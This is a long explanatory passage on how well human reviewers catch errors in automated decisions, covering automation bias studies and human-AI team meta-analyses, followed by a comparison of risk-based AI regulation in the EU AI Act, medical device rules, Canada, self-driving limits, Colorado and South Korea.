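Many organisations that act on uncertain outputs have a person check them first. For example, an officer approves each target, a detective looks at each face match, and a radiologist reads each mammogram. These checks can prevent much harm, but reviewers miss some errors and introduce others.

### What a check does to an error rate

Suppose 5 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, and reviewers who look at every output catch 60 per cent of the errors. The error rate then falls from 5 to 2 per cent. A shop with a marketing list of 10,000 people would send catalogues to 200 wrongly chosen people instead of 500, which hardly matters. A police force that makes 1,000 arrests on the system's advice would make 20 wrongful arrests instead of 50, which is still far too many.

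Reviewers also overrule outputs that were right. Write *e* for the system's error rate, *c* for the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *h* for the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

Review lowers the error rate only if *h* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*). The table keeps *c* at 60 per cent.

| System's error rate | After review, no good outputs changed | After review, 2% of good outputs changed | Review helps if *h* is below |
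|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

Reviewers who improve a poor system can therefore make a good one worse. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, reviewers who wrongly change one in 50 of its correct outputs more than double the error rate.

The harm that remains after a human check depends on which errors remain, as well as how many. A reviewer who can only cancel arrests may let guilty people go but cannot cause a wrongful arrest, so harm may fall even if the number of errors rises. But reviewers may catch mostly harmless mistakes. Bank employees can easily recognise a false fraud flag on a payment that the customer makes every month. They may uphold a false flag on a house deposit because it looks unusual, and the customer could lose the house because of the freeze. Employees who check only flagged payments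 will also miss any fraud that the system failed to flag.

### Trusting the output too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it, without properly weighing the other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, as when a driver follows a satnav past a "road closed" sign. It can also lead them to do nothing when the system misses a problem, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alert has sounded.

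*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would notice that a system was biased. The researchers asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states to diagnose real patients with respiratory failure, based on descriptions of their cases. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

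Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 73 per cent of the time. The standard model's predictions with explanations raised this by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference between those two drops could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations plainly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

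The clinicians answered an online survey, so nobody's health depended on their answers, and they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. They also saw too few predictions to learn from experience that a model was unreliable. In this study, one kind of explanation failed to protect them from a severe bias, but other kinds might do better.

Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The group whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions were error-free. Since all 44 had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

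People can also ignore outputs that are better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports both tendencies in an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at adding numbers or repaid more of the money. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality or from a "fair" model that did not.

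The professionals picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the software put that applicant two grades above the other. Most would have earned more by always following the software. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The generic model favoured men and Germans, and the people who used it shifted their choices against women and Italians. Those with the fair model sometimes overrode it to suit their own preferences, so it reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

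An online game with small payments cannot show how often a real bank's staff would behave this way, but it does show that low trust in a system does not protect people from its biases. They may reject much of its good advice and still accept some of its bad advice.

### Are people and systems better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, a system alone, and people using the system. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

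On average, people working with a system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

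The result also depended on whether people or the system did the task better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the system did better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a research team that used the same procedure for both.

| Task | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
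|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at judging when to trust the software. For example, people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding which of the software's answers to reject.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the output, which is how most human checks work. But the experiments varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

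The same pattern has since reappeared in experiments with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using almost entirely different experiments.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone (*g*) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
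| Comparisons behind the last figure | 370 | 171 |

The two figures for the loss are too imprecise to show that it has grown. Explanations made no significant difference in the earlier review, but in the later one people gained more from AI when it explained its output. People and AI also did better together when they divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experiments with divided work may differ in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement. AI agents found and read the papers for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are well behind those of late 2026.

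How people use a model may matter as much as which model they use. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. Working with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Llama-3.1-8B raised it by an estimated 16, although that model was less accurate than the average person. People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not answer alone. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6 per cent of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3 per cent with Llama.

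Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received a system's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the system got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in their results. Still, an employee looking at a fraud flag is in much the same position as the people who received advice in the older experiment, because they cannot question the classifier and can only look for evidence elsewhere.

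### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a system for long enough may become worse at the task, and so worse at noticing the system's mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

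The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Something other than lost skill could explain the lower detection rate. The centres did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from waiting lists, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients different. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4 per cent and suggests that something else may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues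 interpret that figure differently. They argue that if doctors lose skill, trials that compare examinations with and without the software overstate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison are no longer at their best.

The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill, and they may instead have paid less attention on days without the software. Endoscopists elsewhere have maintained their detection rates after using similar tools. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established way to prevent it.

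### What a useful check needs

To catch a system's mistakes, a reviewer needs to have information the system lacked, or at least to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. However, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and models may make correlated judgements because they rely on the same literature, data or assumptions.

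A second reviewer also helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, a 5 per cent error rate falls to 2 per cent after the first review and 0.8 per cent after the second. If both miss the same errors, it stays at 2 per cent. Asking for a reviewer's judgement before revealing the system's is one way to protect the reviewer's independence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of this with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case separately, and the AI then wrote a summary that drew on both assessments.

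Looking for independent evidence takes time. An employee who must clear 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is enough to read a flag but not to call anyone. The MedPath registration of the ChatGPT trial with 44 physicians lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for speed among the conditions that can worsen automation bias.

A competent reviewer knows where the system tends to fail. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said in interviews that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, a reviewer who wrongly rejects good outputs can't learn from those mistakes.

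Reviewers also need the authority to reject an output. The same professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. A welfare officer's formal power to reject a flag will have little effect if rejecting one takes a page of written reasons and accepting one takes a click, or if the officer has a target for debts recovered.

Finally, errors have to be common enough to keep reviewers alert. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day will see two or three mistakes if 5 per cent are wrong, but only about one every 20 working days if the rate is 1 in 1,000. After weeks of correct outputs, approving the next one becomes a habit. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding false images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags. Other organisations can plant known errors, which also lets them measure how many their reviewers catch. If reviewers find 60 of 100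 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. It may be lower for real errors, which can be subtler than planted ones.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Few rules on human oversight require such a measurement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job the policies give them. The evidence suggests that people often accept bad outputs and override good ones. Green cites judges whose departures from risk scores did harm.

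Green draws a second, more serious objection from this. Requiring human review can make a poor system seem acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting software decide who goes to jail can say that the software only advises a judge, and whether to use it at all then gets less attention. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can both point to the person who approved the output. That person tends to get the blame, even if they had two minutes to decide and no other information.

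This criticism has become more urgent as governments write human review into law. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

Defenders of human review can reply that its poor results come from poor design. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of dividing work between doctors and software that looks for a dangerous lung condition on chest X-rays. The software was more accurate on easy images and the doctors on difficult ones. When the software read every image first and passed the ones it was unsure about to doctors, the results were better than when either worked alone.

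A warning about particular outputs can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

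Qazi and colleagues tested the two aids together, so their trial does not show which one helped. Half of the cases contained an error, probably far more than a doctor would meet in practice, where the traffic light would nearly always be green and might lose its effect. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves.

These results are a better reply to Green's claim about what people can do than to the objection about blame. A well-designed check still misses some errors, and somebody has to take responsibility for them. Green's proposal, which would not remove people from decisions, would require an agency to justify using a system at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of review works. The public would have a chance to examine both before the system went into use. Amsterdam gathered some evidence of this kind in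 its trial of Smart Check and gave up the model as a result.

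## How do current laws sort uses by risk?

Ben Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. Several laws now require something similar, but only for some uses, since a spam filter needs less scrutiny than a program that advises a judge. Governments sort uses by risk in different ways. The European Union relies mainly on a list of purposes, Canada scores the answers to a questionnaire, medical regulators use a grid, and vehicle regulators set limits on conditions such as speed and weather.

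### The four levels of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines risk in the usual way, by the probability and severity of harm. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law sets four levels of risk and assigns specific uses to them. Nobody therefore has to calculate probability and severity for each system.

The EU AI Act's highest risk tier consists of nine banned practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour, inferring the emotions of workers or pupils, and building face databases from pictures scraped from the internet. Another is using only a profile of a person to predict whether they will commit a crime. A reoffending score that also uses facts about past crimes is generally legal but high-risk. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that make child sexual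 abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent.

High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Systems in the next tier down mainly carry transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The law firm COBALT notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Most other software, such as a spam filter or a film recommender, has almost no duties under the Act.

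Some systems fall outside the Act, however much harm they could do. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use a targeting system like Maven without meeting any of the Act's requirements. Robodebt's software would probably be excluded too, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the software followed a fixed rule for dividing annual income into fortnightly amounts.

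### Two routes to high risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk by being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that reads mammograms usually qualifies this way, under the rules on medical devices.

An amendment in 2026 clarified what counts as a safety component. Lift software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger's hand would count because its purpose is to prevent injury, while software that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would count only if its failure could endanger someone. The amendment also moved machinery into a group of products, including cars and aircraft, that are mostly subject to their own safety laws instead of the Act's direct requirements.

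The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as face recognition;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and training;
- employment;
- essential private services and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and democratic processes.

Only the uses named within each area count as high-risk. Credit scoring of individuals is on the list, but the same entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud detector is therefore not high-risk, even if it freezes accounts automatically and a customer misses a rent payment as a result.

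The list also classes searching a police database for an unknown suspect's face as high-risk, but not unlocking a phone with face recognition. The distinction depends on whether the person takes part, which the suspect does not, rather than on the number of comparisons, although in the earlier arithmetic a search of ten million faces produced many more false matches than a single comparison. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude from the high-risk category a camera at a power plant that compares each person at the entrance with everyone allowed inside, because that person has chosen to present their face to get in.

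### Intended purpose

Both routes depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the system's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it.

EU law considers the setting mainly as the provider describes it before the system goes on sale, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If a deployer later gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer that bought a program to summarise customer letters and then used it to rank job applicants would have to meet the requirements for a recruitment system.

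According to the European Commission, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to be involved. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether the employer follows the ranking automatically or only glances at it before reading every application. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

The guidelines appeared on 19 May 2026, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In early September, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presented them as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, says the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so details of the interpretation described here may change.

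### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system off the high-risk list if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exception applies only to the Annex III route, and the system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
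- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

Two versions of the same program can be classified differently. Suppose an immigration office uses software to sort the papers in each visa application into folders for identity documents, travel plans and so on. This is a narrow procedural task. If the software also marks papers as "useful" or "less useful", it probably loses the exception for such tasks, because an official may skip a "less useful" paper that proves the applicant's case.

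A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The European Commission gives the example of software that groups similar court cases, finds earlier decisions and drafts text for the judge's ruling. Grouping the cases would be a preparatory task on its own. But because the groups help determine what the judge reads and which ruling the software suggests, the whole system is high-risk. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that work together.

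A listed system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them. A background check that rates job applicants as low, medium or high risk is profiling, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

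This strict rule is justified because a profile is a judgement about a person, and it can affect how an official reads everything else in the file. In practice, it may be hard to say that the profile only prepared for the decision without influencing it. The uncertainty described earlier also applies fully to profiles, since two people with identical records may behave very differently.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

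### One language model in three uses

Under this approach, a language model's risk level depends on how it is used. Suppose a court uses the same model in three products. The draft guidelines would classify the products as follows.

| Use | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling visitors to the court's website about deadlines and documents | Not high-risk, but must say it is a machine | It does not help a judge decide a case |
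| Improving the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Not high-risk | At most, it improves finished human work |
| Reading the facts of a case and suggesting how earlier rulings apply | High-risk | It helps a judge apply the law |

The model might invent a fact equally often in all three uses. In the second, the judge already knows what the text should say and can reject a change that alters its meaning. In the third, an invented precedent could affect the ruling.

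The classes do not always match the possible loss. If the website's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, someone may lose the right to appeal, and no judge will see the mistake before it does harm. Tools for lawyers are also outside this part of the list, because lawyers do not act on behalf of the court. The use of ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca* would not have counted as high-risk, although it put six invented cases before a judge.

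### General-purpose systems

Many chatbots have no narrow purpose for a regulator to classify. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would therefore consider everything the provider says about the product. If the provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission would treat the high-risk tasks as part of the product's intended purpose. The product would then be high-risk, particularly if it could plausibly do those tasks and the provider could foresee that people would ask it to.

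Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for "every job in your office". Its contract forbids customers to use the chatbot for hiring, but its website shows the chatbot sorting CVs. Under the draft, the ban in the contract would not be enough to avoid the high-risk duties. The company would have to meet those duties or remove the example and make the limit clear in all its materials. If it chose the second option and an employer used the chatbot to choose staff anyway, the employer could become responsible as the provider of a new high-risk system.

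Business groups object that the draft EU guidelines would classify too many products as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*).

### What high-risk systems must do

For as long as a high-risk system is in use, its provider must identify the harm it could do when people use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, reduce that harm, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also choose metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them.

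Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum, and a single figure would make little sense for both a program that marks exams and one that assesses asylum claims. But without a minimum, the provider decides how many errors are too many, subject to a regulator's later review.

Technical standards are supposed to make such duties more concrete. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

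The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, reject its outputs and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though evidence on training and explanations suggests that awareness alone may not protect them. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a face match separately before anyone acts on it, but allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Under Article 26, police who search recorded images for a suspect may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match. Judge Meredith's ruling in Kentucky sets a similar limit on arrests.

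Some deployers must assess how most kinds of high-risk system could affect people's rights before they start using them. This duty applies to public bodies and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, and how they can complain. This duty is closer to Green's proposal than the oversight rule is, although the Act does not require deployers to show by experiment that their staff can catch the system's mistakes.

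### The rules in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
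| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament voted on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), so the adoption date of 29 May given by European Parliament Research cannot be right. The Council, which represents the member states, then gave its final approval, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June. The official text is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

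The delay will have effects beyond the new dates because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has sold even one unit of a model by the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities do have to comply, but not until 2 August 2030, according to the draft guidelines.

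### The medical device grid

Medical regulators have long sorted software by both the seriousness of the patient's condition and how much the software's output drives their care. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid that combines the two. Software in Category IV has the greatest potential effect on patients.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
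|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" care if it guides the next step, for example by picking out patients with early signs of a disease. It "informs" care if it only adds to what a clinician knows, such as by listing treatment options.

Sepsis is a critical condition, so an alert that tells staff which patients to check would fall in category III. A program that used the same estimate to start antibiotics automatically would be in category IV, and one that only added the estimate to a patient's background notes might be in category II. The estimate is equally likely to be wrong in all three cases, but a nurse or doctor has a better chance of catching the mistake when the program does not start treatment by itself.

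The grid distinguishes more levels of risk than a single high-risk class does. It also separates the importance of an output from the seriousness of the condition, which people easily confuse. An output can play a minor part in treating a deadly disease or decide how a rash is treated. But like the EU's list, the grid relies on the maker's description of how clinicians will use the output. If busy doctors treat a list of options as an instruction, the software is driving the patient's care, whatever its category.

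The grid is guidance, and each country writes its own law. Under EU medical device rules, which use a related approach, software that informs diagnosis or treatment starts in a middle risk class and moves to the highest if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm.

### Canada's impact levels

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system in its administrative decisions, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels.

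| Level | Likely effect | How lasting | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | System may make it |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | System may make it |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person must make it |
| IV | Very high | Permanent | A person must make it |

The effects include those on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment. Departments also face stricter requirements for outside review and senior approval as the level rises.

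Answers to questions about the project, the decision, the algorithm and the data add up to a raw impact score. Other questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for these measures, the tool takes 15 per cent off the raw score. Level II ends at 50 per cent of the maximum score, and level III at 75 per cent.

Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has a raw score of 55 per cent, which is level III. Strong safeguards would reduce this to 55 × 0.85, or about 47 per cent, which is level II. The software could then make the final decision without a person. Good data checks and consultation can lower the level because risks and safeguards are combined in a single score. These safeguards can reduce the number of mistakes, but they do not reduce the harm to a family that is wrongly refused a benefit.

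The Canadian rules are broader than the EU's in another respect, because they cover systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. A Canadian department that wanted to copy Robodebt would therefore have to assess it first. A questionnaire might not have stopped the scheme, since Australian officials went ahead despite legal warnings, but it would have required them to record how a false debt would affect the people who received it.

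### Where a self-driving car may drive

Engineers specify the conditions in which a self-driving system is designed to work, called its *operational design domain*. These can include types of road, a geographical area, a maximum speed, the time of day and the weather. A car might drive itself on a dry motorway in daylight but not on a country lane in snow.

Some of these limits keep the system out of conditions in which it is more likely to make mistakes, such as heavy rain that obscures its cameras. Others, such as speed caps, make mistakes less severe. A car at 130 km/h has about 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

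Regulators can change the limits, as they did with UN Regulation 157, an international regulation on automated lane keeping. The first version allowed cars to steer and brake for themselves at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In effect, this limited the systems to motorway traffic jams. A later amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h for systems that meet further requirements.

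When the car approaches the edge of its permitted conditions, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop as safely as it can. This is a form of deferral, but a hospital can leave an uncertain scan in a queue for an hour, while a car at 100 km/h covers nearly 280 metres in ten seconds. Robotaxis without a driver cannot hand over control, so they must stop safely on their own.

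Limits on where and when a car may drive itself depend on how well the car detects its conditions. A limit on self-driving in fog protects nobody if the system does not detect the fog. A limit on speed is much easier to enforce than one on icy roads, because the car always has a reading of its speed but may have to infer that the road ahead is icy.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A person who receives an unfavourable decision is entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if it is technically feasible.

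In August 2025, Colorado legislators delayed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. State political leaders were also working on a narrower replacement for the 2026 session, so the 2024 text is best read as an example of how such a law can be designed, not as Colorado's current law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain areas. These include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loans, public services, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

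If the system qualifies, the company must tell users, manage the risks, protect users and arrange human supervision. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so for now the law depends largely on companies' willingness to comply.

### Which features of the setting count

The schemes take account of different features when they assign a class or set a limit.

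| Scheme | Severity | Reversibility | Influence on the decision | Number affected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Annex III list | Yes, through the choice of uses | When officials add uses | Yes, through Article 6(3) | When officials add uses | No, but duties follow |
| Medical device grid | Yes | Partly, in defining a serious condition | Yes | No | No |
| Canada's levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate test | Partly |
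| Self-driving limits | Yes, mainly through speed | No | Assumed, as the car acts | Partly, through the type of road | Yes |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Yes, through the types of decision | No, but people can appeal | Yes | No | No, but duties follow |
| South Korea's law | Yes | No | Partly | No | No, but duties follow |

When the European Commission adds a use to Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, it must consider how many people the use could harm and how easily they could reverse the outcome. Providers do not repeat this assessment for their own systems, so a recruitment program is in the same class whether it screens 50 applicants a year or five million.

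Uncertainty has little effect on how most of these systems assign risk classes. The two versions of Epic's sepsis alert would fall into the same category of the medical grid, although the new one was much more accurate. The EU would put two credit scorers in the same risk class even if one made three times as many mistakes. Canada's questionnaire asks about data quality and whether the algorithm is hard to explain, which both relate to uncertainty, but it does not use a measured error rate to calculate expected harm.

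The EU classifies systems by purpose rather than accuracy for practical reasons. A regulator often has to classify a system before anyone has tested it in its real setting, and a provider could choose a test that makes its system look good. Accuracy also changes when the people or the base rate change, so a risk class based on accuracy might have to change from one hospital to the next. After classification, the provider has to test the system and state its accuracy.

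Limits on self-driving work differently because regulators can loosen them as evidence accumulates. A company might begin on dry roads in one district, compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers, and then ask for permission to drive in rain or on a faster road. An employer with a hiring program could similarly start by using it only for jobs where it had past results to check against. But the EU would still class the program as high-risk from its first applicant, however narrowly the employer used it.

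## Should rules follow the use, the kind of system or the model?

The EU treats an employer's hiring program as high-risk because of its purpose. Lawmakers could instead write rules for a kind of system, such as programs that classify people, or for the underlying model, which a hiring program may share with thousands of other products. Each approach covers only some of the harms.

### Rules for uses

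*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should normally target uses and their consequences. It starts from the difference between a task-specific system, which its maker builds and tests for one defined task, and a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks its maker never specified.

Credit scorers and tenant-screening programs raise similar worries about discrimination, privacy and the chance to contest a decision, so one set of rules can cover both. The risks of a general-purpose model vary more with its use. It might put unsuitable content in a children's story, leak a secret or cite an invented precedent when drafting a contract, or introduce a security hole when repairing a program. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size. A rule for all of them has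 little else to refer to, so it tends to cover each use only superficially.

General-purpose models are also harder to test. A lender can compare a credit-scoring model's predictions with the outcomes of past loans left out of its training data, and an outside auditor can repeat the calculation. A general-purpose model has no single task to check. Developers use benchmarks, but the questions often differ from what people ask in practice, and a company can change the results by rewording the model's instructions or training it further. The medical chatbots named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when tested alone but much less often with real users, so testing a model by itself may reveal little about how it performs in use.

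Some laws therefore fall back on computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider then has extra duties to test the model and report serious incidents. This threshold is easy to check and applies before anyone is hurt. But Wang and colleagues argue that computing power is a poor guide to harm. Bots that spread false information need little of it, while a harmless climate model may need a lot.

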